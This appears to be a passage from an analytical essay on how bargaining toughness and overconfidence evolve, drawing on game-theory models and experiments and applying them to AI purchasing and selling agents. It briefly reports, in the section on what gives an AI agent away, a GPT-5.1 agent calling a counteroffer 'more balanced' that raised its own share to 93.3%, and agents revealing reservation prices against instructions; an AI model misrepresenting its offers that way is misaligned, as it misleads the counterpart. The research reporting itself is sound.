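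In *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences*, Heifetz, Segev and Talley (2004) analyse a case where the seller's and the buyer's valuations are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They describe a bargaining procedure by the probability of a trade and the average price for each pair of valuations. Let *P* be the overall probability of trade and *U* the seller's average gain per negotiation. If the agents have biases, a trade looks worthwhile over a narrower range of valuations, and they assume that the same procedure still applies, scaled down to that range.

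A small bias *e* on the seller's side adds *e* to the real gain from every completed deal. If *P* is the chance of a deal, this raises the seller's average gain, *U*, by *P* × *e*. The narrower range lowers *U* by about 3*U* × *e*, because it shrinks both the chance of a deal and the apparent gain within each deal. A little toughness therefore benefits the seller if *U*/*P* is below 1/3, meaning that the seller gains less than a third of the full range of valuations in an average completed deal. The same condition applies to the buyer, and the two conditions together define the class. Nearly all the bargaining equilibria that Heifetz, Segev and Talley found in the literature meet both.

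A procedure fails the test if it allows only very profitable deals. For example, a procedure that allowed a trade only when the buyer's valuation exceeded the seller's by at least 1/2 would leave no room for bias, because the average gain per completed deal would be exactly 1/3 on each side. But it would also block so many good trades that the two sides' combined gain would be only 0.083, less than tough agents gain under an ordinary procedure.

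The main example is a sealed-bid auction with one seller and one buyer. Each names a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Even accurate bargainers ask for more or offer less than their true valuations, so they trade only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25, which happens 28% of the time. The stable bias is 0.1 on each side. This bias raises the required difference to 0.4, which lowers the probability of trade to 18% and the total gain from 0.141 to 0.108.

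The same formulas give the seller's average gain when only one side is biased by 0.1:

| | Buyer's agent accurate | Buyer's agent biased |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent accurate | 0.070 | 0.051 |
| Seller's agent biased | 0.074 | 0.054 |

Each side does better with a biased agent whichever kind the other side uses, but both do worse when both use one than when neither does. This is a prisoners' dilemma, though the incentive to switch is small. The first seller to switch gains about 5%, whereas a bias of 1/4 raised the gain by 31% in the example where both sides knew the surplus. Clients might well not notice 5% amid the ordinary variation in procurement results, and selection for biased agents would then be slow.

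Extreme toughness dies out because, as the bias increases, the benefit per deal grows in proportion but the number of deals keeps falling. Against an accurate buyer, a seller's agent with a bias above roughly 0.23 does worse than one with no bias. Any loss from an impasse beyond the lost surplus would change these figures.

An experiment with human subjects supports one part of this picture, that overconfidence mainly prevents smaller deals. In *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, pairs of people did an easy or a hard task and then bargained over a surplus. Easy tasks tend to make people overrate their performance relative to others. Bargaining failed more than three times as often after the easy task than after the hard one, especially when the surplus was low. When the surplus was high, every pair that had done the easy task reached a deal, and most split the money equally.

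### Bias about conflict

The same trade-off is harsher between states, where failed talks can end in war. In *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences*, Little and Zeitzoff (2017) take a standard model of bargaining under the threat of conflict and let actors' feelings about conflict differ from its real effect on their resources. Actors who end up with more resources reproduce more. "Irrationally" tough actors get better bargains but also fight more wasteful conflicts, and the biases that evolve inevitably lead to some conflict.

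An actor that overrates how well it would do in a war resembles a purchasing agent that thinks the rival supplier is cheaper than it is, since both overrate what happens if talks fail. In Little and Zeitzoff's model, selection inevitably leads to fighting, rather than to an equal split as in Ellingsen's, because the bias that improves the bargain also causes the fighting. A failed purchase is not a war, though, and the two effects need not be similar in size.

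### What the bias would be in an AI agent

None of these models is about software, so any parallel is an interpretation. The most direct parallel is an agent that misjudges the market, for instance by mistaking an old or optimistic quote for a firm offer. Hammond and colleagues warn about agents that train against too narrow a range of counterparts. Such an agent would also fit if it came to expect concessions that real suppliers don't make.

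A client can produce the same behaviour on purpose. The pump maker could tell its agent that the rival quote is $98,000, or instruct it to assume that a better supplier is always available. The agent would then bargain in good faith from a false limit, while the purchasing department planned with the true figure. Heifetz, Segev and Talley describe the human bias in a similar way, as a shift that lasts only as long as the bargaining, but people can't switch it on at will. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), sellers' agents running on several small OpenAI models often revealed their reservation prices early in the talks, against their instructions. An agent given an inflated limit could presumably reveal it just as easily, and the other side might take it as genuine.

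Training is a third possible source. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes how a buyer agent, Qwen3-30B, learned from the results of its own negotiations. At first it opened with offers close to its full budget. Within a dozen rounds of training it was opening far lower, and sellers kept walking away, so its deal rate fell to the lowest of the whole run. It then moderated its offers, but between rounds 30 and 60 it lowered its opening offers again, this time while arguing more persuasively. The early part of training looks rather like the elimination of extreme types in the models, although here a single agent was learning and no clients were choosing between agents.

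But a low opening offer differs from a valuation bias, because a buyer's agent can open at $70,000 and still accept $109,000 at the end if it has to. Such an agent may do well without any false belief about its alternatives, because opening offers strongly influence other AI agents. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that final agreements between language-model agents depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on what the two sides valued. The influence varies with who makes the first offer and which term is being negotiated. In the supply-contract negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the correlation between opening and final terms when the seller went first was 0.16 for quantities and 0.38 for payments. Buyers' opening offers had a stronger influence.

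If training or competition rewards extreme opening offers, the resulting agents might get better prices and lose few deals, as long as the other side doesn't leave before they concede. But an agent with an inflated limit on what it will accept loses every deal that falls short of that limit, however patient the other side is.

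## Whether the counterpart can tell what it faces

Real counterparts often can't tell whether a demand will move, although the flexible agents in the examples so far could. When the seal maker's agent receives a "final" offer of $89,000, the sender may be a rigid agent or a flexible one that is bluffing.

### How much recognition toughness needs

Suppose a flexible agent recognises a rigid one with probability *q* and then accepts what is left. Otherwise it takes the rigid agent for another flexible one and insists on half, and the talks end in an impasse. Let *c* be the disagreement cost that each side then bears, as a fraction of the surplus. The first rigid agent in a flexible market, with a demand of *d*, gets on average

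*q* × *d* − (1 − *q*) × *c*.

The flexible agents around it get 1/2 from each other, so the newcomer gains clients only if

*q* > (1/2 + *c*) / (*d* + *c*).

If a rigid agent demands 0.7 of the surplus and disagreement costs nothing, its vendor loses clients from the start unless counterparts recognise the agent more than 71% of the time. The threshold rises to 83% if an impasse also costs each side half the surplus, which is $15,000 in the pump maker's case.

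Above the threshold, rigid agents spread, but less than with perfect recognition. Without a disagreement cost, their stable share is (*qd* − 1/2) / (*q* − 1/2), which is 40% when *q* is 1 but only 20% when *q* is 0.8. About 10% of talks fail when *q* is 0.8, compared with 16% under perfect recognition. Greedier agents need less recognition to spread. A demand of 0.9 gives an advantage once counterparts spot it 56% of the time.

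A flexible agent that recognises a rigid one gets 0.3 instead of nothing, so every client wants an agent that is good at recognising them. But this skill also lets rigid agents into the market. If no agent had it, all would insist on half, like Ellingsen's fair agents, and a newcomer that demanded 0.7 would never close a deal.

The benefit of a valuation bias also depends on whether the counterpart recognises it. In the example where the surplus is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent with a bias of 1/4 meets an accurate counterpart. If the counterpart recognises the bias and accommodates it, the biased agent averages about 0.33. If the counterpart doesn't recognise it and insists on half the true surplus, the biased agent rejects every deal in which its half is less than 1/4. It then averages 0.19, less than the 0.25 it would get with no bias.

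For small biases, though, there is no threshold. If the counterpart sees a bias of *t* with probability *q*, the biased agent averages

[1 + *q*(2*t* − 3*t*²) − 4(1 − *q*)*t*²] / 4.

When *t* is small, the squared terms hardly matter and the gain is about *qt*/2, which is positive for any *q* above zero. The best bias against an accurate counterpart is *q*/(4 − *q*).

| Chance that the counterpart sees the bias | Best bias | If surpluses range up to $60,000 |
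|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | $0 |
| 20% | 0.05 | $3,200 |
| 50% | 0.14 | $8,600 |
| 100% | 0.33 | $20,000 |

A demand for 0.7 loses the whole deal every time the counterpart fails to recognise it, whereas an unrecognised small bias loses only the few deals that were barely worth making. So in a market where counterparts can tell a little about each other, one would expect mild overconfidence rather than flat refusals to move. Heifetz and colleagues found something similar in an example with noisy observation. The population didn't converge on accurate players, just as in their general proof, which assumes that players observe each other's bias perfectly.

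### When types stay hidden

Poulsen compared the two-stage demand game, in which toughness survives, with the ultimatum game. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it, and if it is rejected both get nothing. Selection eliminates all tough behaviour in this game if the proposer can't directly observe that the responder is committed to rejecting low offers. A responder that refuses anything below 40% does well if the proposer knows this and offers 40%. If the proposer doesn't know, it offers whatever most responders accept, and the tough responder gets nothing when that offer is below 40%.

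Several theorists have proved more general versions of this. *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, by Ely and Yilankaya, models individuals who choose whatever suits their own preferences, which may differ from the payoffs that decide which individuals multiply. If nobody can observe anyone else's preferences, the population as a whole must end up playing a Nash equilibrium of the game with the true payoffs. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya confirmed this in a more general model in 2007. In *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (2001), Ok and Vega-Redondo studied players who meet in subgroups of a society. They proved that when preferences are hidden and the subgroups are numerous, a population of players who pursue only their own material payoff is locally stable in essentially any standard environment.

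A counterpart can't respond to a bias it can't see, so the bias only harms the agent by causing it to make mistakes.

These theorems remove the advantage of *being* tough, but they don't guarantee equal splits, because the demand game has many equilibria. If 57% of agents always demand 0.7 and 43% always demand 0.3, each kind averages 0.3, no other demand does better, and a third of all talks fail. This is a Nash equilibrium of the true payoffs, even though no agent can tell which kind it faces. Still, such a market wouldn't grow out of one where everyone demands half, since the first agent to demand 0.7 would get nothing.

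According to Alger and Weibull's survey *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (2018), hidden preferences lead evolution to favour material self-interest only if the population is also large and so well mixed that rare newcomers almost never meet each other. A market with a handful of vendors may not meet these conditions. A vendor that updates its agent for all clients overnight could turn a fifth of the market into "newcomers" at once. In a single pool this probably works against rigid agents, because they get nothing when they meet each other.

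The outcome is less settled when counterparts have a little information about what they face. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that even a rare signal can destabilise an equilibrium that is stable when preferences are hidden, if the signal fully reveals the other side's preferences. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (2017) adds that the equilibrium remains stable if the signal is almost uninformative, however often it arrives. These results concern only strict equilibria, where any player who changes their demand does worse, such as a market where everyone demands half.

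In bargaining, an agent could exploit a rare but complete signal by insisting on 0.7 only when it knows the counterpart has seen its commitment, and asking for half otherwise. In a flexible market it would average more than half for any *q* above zero. The 71% threshold applies only to a rigid agent that can't tell whether the counterpart has seen its commitment.

Occasional recognition can help cooperative agents too. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) extends the theory to separate groups, such as buyers and sellers. It finds that if agents have some chance of seeing the other side's preferences, an outcome's efficiency affects whether it lasts. Some outcomes that are stable when preferences are hidden then become unstable.

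### Finding out during the talks

A counterpart might learn what it faces by watching how the other side bargains. In the standard model of this, which the economists Abreu and Gul published in 2000, both players first announce a demand. If the demands are incompatible, each waits for the other to concede while delay reduces the value of the deal. Each player has some probability of being obstinate, in which case it never concedes.

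Ordinary players are hard to tell apart from obstinate ones because they imitate them. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer explain in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2008) that a player who makes a demand no obstinate player would make immediately reveals that they can be made to concede, and the opponent then takes all the gains.

Suppose one agent in ten is obstinate and demands 0.7 of the deal. In the model every flexible agent also demands 0.7, so the opening demand doesn't reveal which agents are obstinate. An agent that concedes now gets 0.3. If it waits, the other side may concede and leave it 0.7, but each week of delay shrinks the deal's value by 10%, which takes 0.03 off the 0.3. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance that the other side concedes that week, times the extra 0.4, makes up for the 0.03. Flexible agents therefore concede at random times, so that a side still holding out has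 about a 7.5% chance of conceding each week. After 31 weeks, when less than 5% of the deal's value is left, every flexible agent has conceded and anyone still holding out must be obstinate.

In this example flexible agents average 0.3 and obstinate ones 0.299. The small difference comes from the rare talks in which two obstinate agents meet. A client comparing an obstinate agent with a flexible one that imitates it well would see almost the same results, so selection would hardly favour either. Both do much worse than the 0.5 that agents would average if none were obstinate, and nearly all of the loss comes from delay rather than from failed talks.

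An agent gains, however, if counterparts think it *more* likely to be obstinate than they are. In the version of the model in *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026), the side with the weaker reputation concedes immediately with a probability of one minus the ratio of the weaker reputation to the stronger. If one agent seems obstinate with a probability of 20% and the other with 10%, the second concedes at once half the time, and the first gets an average payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.3, whether or not it would ever have given way.

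Embrey and colleagues tested the model on students at New York University. In each of 15 rounds, randomly paired participants each demanded between 0 and 30 points from a total of 30. If their demands added up to more than 30, the points shrank by about 1% a second until one of them conceded. In the control sessions, all 34 bargainers were human. In the other sessions, 42 students could also be paired with computer players that always demanded 20 and never conceded. The students knew this, and knew that their chance of meeting a computer player was 2 in 15.

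Demands for 20 points rose from 6.9% of the students' demands to 34.9%, while demands for exactly half fell from 33.1% to 14.3%. Some students adapted in the opposite way and asked for just 10, the amount a computer would leave them. These demands rose from 2% to 10.6%. So a small minority of rigid players led many students to imitate them and a few to give in before the talks began.

The students held out for much longer than the model predicts. When both had demanded 20, they took 348 seconds on average to settle, compared with a predicted average of 100 seconds or less. After 348 seconds, only 3% of the points remain. Average earnings over the 15 rounds fell from 210 points to 190, while immediate equal splits would have earned 225. In a second experiment, Embrey and colleagues made sure everyone knew exactly which obstinate demands were possible. Behaviour came closer to the predictions,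 but the students still chose the more aggressive demands more often than predicted and took longer to settle.

The model's unique prediction also depends on what the stubborn players can choose. In Abreu and Gul's version, they can't choose anything. Sanktjohanser compares them to an employee whose manager passes on a demand and leaves no room to negotiate, which fits an AI agent with a fixed price in its settings. But the client who enters the price knows the agent can't move from it and can choose the price accordingly. When Sanktjohanser let stubborn players choose their own opening demand, the model no longer gave a unique prediction, and almost any payoff and any length of delay became possible.

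### What gives an AI agent away

Two human negotiators may meet once a year, but one AI agent, such as Vertice's Ana, can conduct thousands of talks. A supplier that sells to a hundred clients of the same AI vendor faces much the same negotiating policy a hundred times and can compare the records.

Suppose the seal maker initially thinks a vendor's agent has a 10% chance of being rigid, and that a flexible agent sticks to its opening price in 30% of talks. If the agent doesn't move in three talks, the probability that it is rigid rises to 80%. That is above the 71% threshold, if one treats this probability as the chance that the seal maker gives way. If flexible agents imitate rigid ones by sticking to their opening price in 90% of talks, the same three talks raise the probability only to 13%, and it takes about 35 talks to reach 80%. A large supplier might have that many on record, but a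 small one wouldn't unless suppliers pooled their experience.

The vendor's name is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because each client sets its own limits. An agent that refused to go above $89,000 for one client may be allowed to pay $105,000 for another. Counterparts don't see these instructions. A language model may reveal them by accident, as the sellers' agents in *LLM Rationalis?* did with their reservation prices, but its statements about its own flexibility are poor evidence. In a trading experiment in *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on GPT-5.1 described as "more balanced" a counteroffer that raised its own share from 26.7% to 93.3%. The counterpart noticed and objected, and they reached a more even agreement.

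A record of many talks can also hurt a tough agent. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser analyse a player who bargains with two opponents at once and is either obstinate with both or with neither. Everyone sees every concession, so a player who gives way to one opponent can no longer pass for obstinate with the other. If one of the opponents starts with the strongest reputation for obstinacy of the three, the player bargaining with both never does better than in two separate negotiations and can do worse. Their main example is a sovereign borrower with several groups of creditors, but an AI policy that bargains with hundreds of suppliers is in a similar position. Procurement deals are usually confidential, which weakens the effect but may not remove it. In an extension of the model, the second opponent learns only that the first talks ended in an agreement, not who conceded, and still treats this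 as evidence that the player is flexible.

Identifiers for AI agents make it easier to build such a record. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes several recent systems. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses a signed mandate to show that the user authorised a particular transaction. These systems establish who is acting and with whose permission, but not how the agent bargains. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes signatures that link an agent's output to the company that released it, but stresses that they are not evidence about the agent's behaviour.

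A mandate could reveal more if it included the agent's price limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines *attestation* as a verifiable claim, for instance about an agent's model version or permissions, that a counterparty can use without trusting its issuer. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a strict way to enforce such permissions. The agent must prove that each action keeps to the client's contract, and a small checking program blocks any action whose proof fails. The worked example is a travel agent that can't spend more than 2,000.

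If the pump maker wrote a ceiling of $89,000 into a contract of this kind and let the seal maker inspect it, the seal maker would know that the pump maker's agent was rigid. Flexible agents couldn't pretend to be rigid, because their contracts would show a higher ceiling. The pump maker could also show the contract only to suppliers able to check it and bargain normally with the rest, which is the strategy that needs no minimum level of recognition.

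The proof shows that the agent can't pay more than $89,000 today, but its client, the pump maker, could write a new contract tomorrow with a ceiling of $95,000. A seal maker that expects this has little reason to give way. An attested limit therefore makes an agent credibly rigid only if changing the limit is slow or expensive, or if the client has many similar purchases and doesn't want to be known for changing its mind.

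### Proof of restraint

Attestation could also make agents softer. In *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026), a seller and a buyer each give their agent a fixed rule, which it applies to its own estimate of what the product is worth to the buyer. Suppose both companies think the buyer should keep 20% of that value. The seller's agent estimates the value at $120,000 and asks for $96,000. The buyer's agent estimates it at $110,000 and won't pay more than $88,000. The talks fail even though the companies agree on how to divide the value.

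Xie distinguishes two things the seller could prove. Signal attestation shows what information its agent received about the buyer's value. In the example, evidence behind the $120,000 estimate might persuade the buyer's agent that the higher price is justified. Execution attestation shows that the seller's agent followed the rule it had committed to, rather than charging as much as it thought the buyer would pay. Proof that the agent followed its rule doesn't settle a disagreement about the value, and neither proof shows what the product is worth.

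Xie argues that without any proof, clients on both sides have reason to give their agents rigid instructions. The buyer can't tell a restrained seller from an exploitative one, so it tells its agent to insist on a large share of the gain. The seller gains little from restraint it can't prove. In a numerical example, the buyer can require its agent to secure either 5% or 25% of the estimated value. Without execution attestation, the only equilibrium has the seller pricing freely and the buyer insisting on 25%. With attestation, the seller limits its prices and the buyer asks for just 5%. The seller's payoff rises from 0.854 to 1.099, before the cost of attestation.

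The example shows that such a shift is possible, but not that it is likely. The product is worth 1.6 on average, and the buyer's choice between 5% and 25% depends on differences of less than 0.005, so slightly different numbers could remove the effect. Xie also assumes that clients can't easily override their agents' rules. Part of the benefit to the seller comes from future business with the same buyer, and a seller that can return under a new identity has little reason to protect that business.

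Xie's buyers demand a large share because they fear exploitation, while the rigid agents in the demand game do it to make the counterpart retreat. Rigid agents need the counterpart to recognise that they are rigid, and proof of a fixed price limit lets it do so. Proof that an agent follows a restrained rule removes the reason for Xie's buyers to be tough. Whether more transparency makes a market tougher therefore depends partly on what vendors choose to prove. A vendor whose selling point is low prices would presumably rather prove the price limit.

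### Knowing the limit without knowing the type

An agent's type and its reservation price are separate pieces of information. The seal maker may know that the pump maker could pay up to $110,000 and still not know whether the pump maker's agent will ever go above $89,000. If it knows that the agent won't, it doesn't need the pump maker's reservation price and only has to compare $89,000 with its own floor of $80,000.

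Rigid agents gain when counterparts learn that they are rigid, but agents with an inflated limit lose when counterparts learn the true one, at least if the inflation was deliberate. The pump maker that told its agent to treat a quote of $110,000 as $98,000 needs the seller to respond to the lower figure, which the seller would not do if it had proof of the real quote.

Erdogan and colleagues tested how disclosing limits affects trade between language-model agents. They ran ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, in controlled markets and instructed each agent to maximise its own gain. In the bargaining game, a seller with a private cost and a buyer with a private value exchanged two, four or six messages about one price. In one condition the agents learned only whether a profitable price existed, and in another they learned each other's exact cost and value. They never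 learned how hard the other side would bargain.

Knowing the other side's exact limit often led to more deals but less equal ones. With four messages, pairs of GPT-5.1 agents agreed in 93% of negotiations when they knew each other's limits and in 70% when they didn't. Erdogan and colleagues also scored how evenly the agents divided the surplus, with 1 for an equal split. Among completed deals, knowing the limits lowered the average score from 0.84, equivalent to a 70–30 split, to 0.24, equivalent to a split of about 94–6. The side that made the first offer had the advantage. With only two messages, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97% of the surplus when they made the first offer and 0.4% when they responded.

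An agent that knows the other side's limit can ask for nearly everything, and in a short negotiation the other side accepts. This resembles an ultimatum game in which no responder has committed to rejecting low offers. An agent that would credibly refuse less than 30% of the surplus would do well in that setting, which suggests that disclosing limits could raise the value of being recognisably tough. Longer talks reduced the problem for most models. With six messages, full information improved the combined score for agreement and balance in seven of the ten models, but Grok 4.7 agents still divided the surplus about as unevenly as a 96–4 split.

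In auctions, the same information caused agents to miss profitable deals. Three buyers and three sellers each named one price simultaneously, and a clearing rule matched the highest bids with the lowest asks. When agents knew everybody's exact values and costs, rather than only how the participants ranked, sellers asked for more above their costs in every model, and buyers bid further below their values in every model but one. Agents' share of the maximum gains fell from 95% to 64% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97% to 62% for Grok 4.7. The ranking of the submitted prices still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but deals failed because both sides tried to take most of a surplus whose size they now knew, and neither could see how much the other would demand.

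Those results come from copies of a single model dealing with each other, while competing vendors may use different models. Erdogan and colleagues also tried all six pairings of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3. In bargaining, full information helped every pairing when the surplus was small, probably because agents could find the narrow range of prices that suited both. When the surplus was large, it hurt all three pairings that included GPT-5.1, by 13 to 28 points out of 100, and helped the other three slightly. In auctions it hurt all six. Each model ran with the same general instructions throughout, so the experiments don't show what would happen if the agents could also look up each other's bargaining records.

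## What a failed negotiation costs

In most of the examples so far, an impasse cost each side only its share of the surplus. Real impasses can cost more. If the pump maker and the seal maker fail to agree, the pump maker loses its $15,000 share and may also suffer a direct loss, such as the $12,000 for the stopped pump line. Even if the companies settle, a month's delay causes losses of its own. The seal maker may also not bother to quote next time, in which case the pump maker loses future business with it.

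Lost future business is the easiest of these costs to overlook because it doesn't appear on an invoice. Suppose the two companies expect to sign four more contracts, each worth $15,000 to each side, and an impasse now has a 25% chance of ending the relationship. The expected loss is $15,000 for each side, which is more than the cost of the stopped line.

Direct losses and lost business are costs beyond the forgone surplus, so both can count towards *c*, each side's disagreement cost as a fraction of the surplus. Delay instead reduces the value of a deal that still happens.

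### Rigid agents when failure costs more

In the example with rigid demands of 0.7, a disagreement cost changes only what two rigid agents get from each other, which falls from 0 to −*c*. If a proportion *p* of agents are rigid, a rigid agent now averages

0.7 × (1 − *p*) − *c* × *p*,

while a flexible agent's average stays the same, because flexible agents never reach an impasse. For any rigid demand *d*, the stable share becomes

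*p* = (*d* − 1/2) / (1/2 + *c*).

| Disagreement cost per side | Stable share of rigid agents | Talks that fail | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 16% | 0.42 |
| Half the surplus | 20% | 4% | 0.46 |
| Twice the surplus | 8% | 0.6% | 0.48 |

Clients do better on average when a failed negotiation hurts them more, because rigid agents are then rarer. A flexible agent's gain depends only on how often it meets a rigid one, so clients with flexible agents do better. At the stable share of rigid agents, both kinds gain the same, so clients with rigid agents do better too.

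However, the share stays above zero no matter how large *c* is. A lone rigid agent in a flexible market never meets another rigid agent, so it never incurs *c*, provided that its counterparts recognise that it is rigid.

The table's figures also depend on failure hurting both sides equally. In the seal negotiation, an impasse stops the pump maker's line, while the seal maker can sell its factory time to another customer. Suppose buyers' and sellers' agents compete for clients in separate groups, and only buyers lose $12,000, or 0.4 of the surplus, in an impasse. A rigid buyer's agent then does better than a flexible one only while fewer than 22% of sellers' agents are rigid, but a rigid seller's agent does better while fewer than 40% of buyers' agents are. If both groups start at 30% rigid, buyers switch to flexible agents and sellers to rigid ones, until every seller takes 0.7 of the surplus.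 No talks fail at that point, but buyers pay $6,000 more per contract than they would at an equal split, because only they lose money in an impasse.

### Biased agents when failure costs more

For agents that overrate their outside option, the effect of a disagreement cost depends on what one measures the bias against. Take the earlier example where the surplus is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and let *c* now be a fraction of the largest possible surplus. If the agents ignore the disagreement cost while they bargain, they still make a deal only when the surplus is at least *t*₁ + *t*₂, the sum of their biases. Agent 1's average gain is

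(1 − *t*₁ − *t*₂) × (1 + 3*t*₁ − *t*₂) / 4 − *c* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂).

Its derivative with respect to *t*₁ is (1 − 3*t*₁ − *t*₂)/2 − *c*. When both agents have the same bias, this is zero at

*t* = 1/4 − *c*/2,

and the share of deals lost, which is twice the bias, falls from 1/2 to 1/2 − *c*.

If surpluses range up to $60,000 and an impasse costs each side $12,000, *c* is 0.2. The stable bias falls from $15,000 to $9,000 and the failure rate from 50% to 30%. A buyer's agent with a rival quote of $110,000 will now accept a price of up to $101,000, instead of $95,000.

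But a buyer that faces a $12,000 stoppage should be willing to pay $122,000. If both agents take the cost into account, their combined gain from a deal rises by 2*c*, and they make one whenever the surplus plus 2*c* is at least *t*₁ + *t*₂. The same calculation then gives a stable bias of 1/4 + *c*/2, which is $21,000. The buyer's agent looks much tougher with this larger bias, but its limit is still $101,000 ($122,000 minus $21,000), so it accepts and refuses exactly the same prices as before, and 30% of talks still fail.

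The cost of failure added $12,000 to the price the buyer should accept, but selection added only $6,000 to the price its agent accepts. Costly failure therefore leads to more deals without making agents more realistic. It also doesn't change the price when both sides bear the same cost, because they concede equally and still settle at the midpoint.

Clients don't necessarily benefit here, either. With the $12,000 cost, their average gain falls from $11,250 to $10,050, because three in ten talks still fail and each failure now costs more. Clients do better than when failure is free only if the cost exceeds $20,000, a third of the largest surplus.

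### Choosing how tough to be

The agents in these examples never decide how much risk to take, but in the model in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020), each side chooses a level of toughness, from zero upwards. Being tougher gets a side a larger share of any deal but raises the risk of no deal. In the basic example, a side's share is its own toughness divided by the two sides' total toughness, and the probability of breakdown is that total divided by 12.

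Both sides choose a toughness of 3. They split the surplus equally when they agree, but half of all talks fail, so each averages 0.25 of the surplus. If both chose 1 instead, each would average 0.42, but either could then raise its toughness to about 2.5 and average 0.51.

Rasmusen also tries a version where the risk of breakdown rises exponentially with toughness. At first, 60% of talks fail and each side averages 0.20. Tripling the parameter that governs the risk reduces failures to 14% and raises the average to 0.43. As with rigid agents, making toughness riskier leaves both sides better off.

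One side may also be better at being tough without losing the deal, a skill that a good negotiation vendor would presumably like to offer. In Rasmusen's example, the more skilled side takes 80% of each completed deal instead of 50%. But the share of negotiations that fail rises from 60% to 72%, so its average gain only rises from 0.20 to 0.22. The other side's average gain falls from 0.20 to about 0.06.

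When a breakdown only postpones the deal to another round, both sides are tougher if the discount rate is lower. At a rate of 10% a round, each side chooses a toughness of 4.6, and about 77% of rounds fail. At 1%, they choose 5.5, about 91% of rounds fail, and a deal comes after ten failed rounds on average. Despite these failures, each side averages 0.38 at the 10% rate and 0.45 at the 1% rate, well above the 0.25 they get when a breakdown is final. If the two sides differ in patience, the more impatient one is less tough and gets the smaller share.

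Two AI agents can get through ten failed rounds in a few minutes, so they may be near the low end of this range. If so, we would expect many rejected offers but few lost deals, at least until a delivery date or an expiring contract makes further delay damaging.

### Rival suppliers as a limit on toughness

A rigid agent that demands 70% of the surplus always leaves its counterpart something, because the surplus counts only what a deal adds to the outside option. In practice, though, the agent insists on a price, which stays the same even if the counterpart's outside option improves. If the seal maker's rigid agent asks for $101,000, the pump maker saves $9,000 compared with the rival quote of $110,000. If a third company then offers the seals for $100,000, the pump maker can save $10,000 by going there. That is a third of the original $30,000 surplus, more than the 30% the rigid demand leaves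 it, so a flexible agent turns the demand down.

The seller's agent could still hold firm at $99,000. But rival suppliers limit how much a rigid agent can ask, and a quote of $82,000 from one of them would leave only $2,000 to bargain over.

Outside options can also stop flexible agents from pretending to be rigid, which they do in Abreu and Gul's model in the hope that the other side gives in. Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, found that pretending gains nothing if the other side does better by leaving than by accepting the obstinate demand, because it will then leave rather than give in. Their model has a single equilibrium, in which flexible parties reveal that they are flexible as soon as they can.

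Bargaining can end without delay even if the seller doesn't know the buyer's alternatives. *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026) models a buyer whose valuation and outside option are private, with some bargainers committed to a fixed price. If the range of possible buyers and commitments is wide and commitment is very rare, the buyer immediately either accepts the seller's price or leaves.

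In evolutionary models, too, a side gets at least its outside option, but the models may not predict how much more it gets. In Torstensson (2005), *Evolutionary Stability in Bargaining with an Asymmetric Breakdown Point*, only one side gets anything if the talks break down. If that payoff is more than half the surplus, every split that gives this side at least as much can be stable. A side that would get 0.6 from a breakdown could end up with 0.6 or 0.9 of the surplus.

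The limit is weaker when the alternative is another negotiation in the same market. A pump maker that leaves one rigid seller may meet another. Atakan and Ekmekci (2014), in *Bargaining and Reputation in Search Markets*, model such a market and construct an equilibrium with long delays and occasional breakdowns. In the working-paper version, they stress that inflexible bargainers substantially affect prices and efficiency even when their number is negligible.

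A rough calculation shows one reason why the alternative gets worse as rigid agents spread. Suppose a buyer's agent gets 0.5 from a flexible seller and 0.3 from a rigid one, and finding another seller costs a fraction *s* of the surplus. If a share *p* of sellers are rigid, the agent needs 1/(1 − *p*) searches on average to find a flexible one. Leaving is worthwhile only if

*s* < 0.2 × (1 − *p*).

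With a surplus of $30,000 and 10% of sellers rigid, the agent should leave if a search costs less than $5,400. If 80% of sellers are rigid, that threshold falls to $1,200. Rival suppliers therefore restrain a rigid seller most while rigid sellers are still rare.

### Outside options in the laboratory

*The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022) tested Compte and Jehiel's prediction on 392 students in Oslo and Copenhagen, who played 2,180 bargaining games. Two players took turns proposing how to divide a pie that shrank by 10% after every round. In some sessions, students knew they had a 25% chance of facing a computer player that demanded 70% and never accepted less. In some sessions, either player could also end the talks on their turn, and each then received a third of the pie's value at that point. Leaving was therefore slightly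 better than accepting the computer's offer of 30%.

When students faced computer players and couldn't leave, 45% of their opening demands were for exactly 70%. When they could leave, 13% were. The average delay between human players fell from 1.6 rounds to 0.3. (All these results leave out the first three games, in which the students were still learning.)

Without computer players, few students imitated obstinate bargainers. When students couldn't leave, 11% of opening demands were for more than two thirds, compared with 10% when they could. Heggedal and colleagues think the students lacked a shared idea of what an obstinate bargainer would ask for, and that the computer players supplied one. A widely used AI agent with a well-known fixed demand might also supply one in a real market.

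Heggedal and colleagues estimate that 10 to 13% of the students were simply obstinate. These students kept demanding more than two thirds in later games, although their counterparts almost always responded by leaving.

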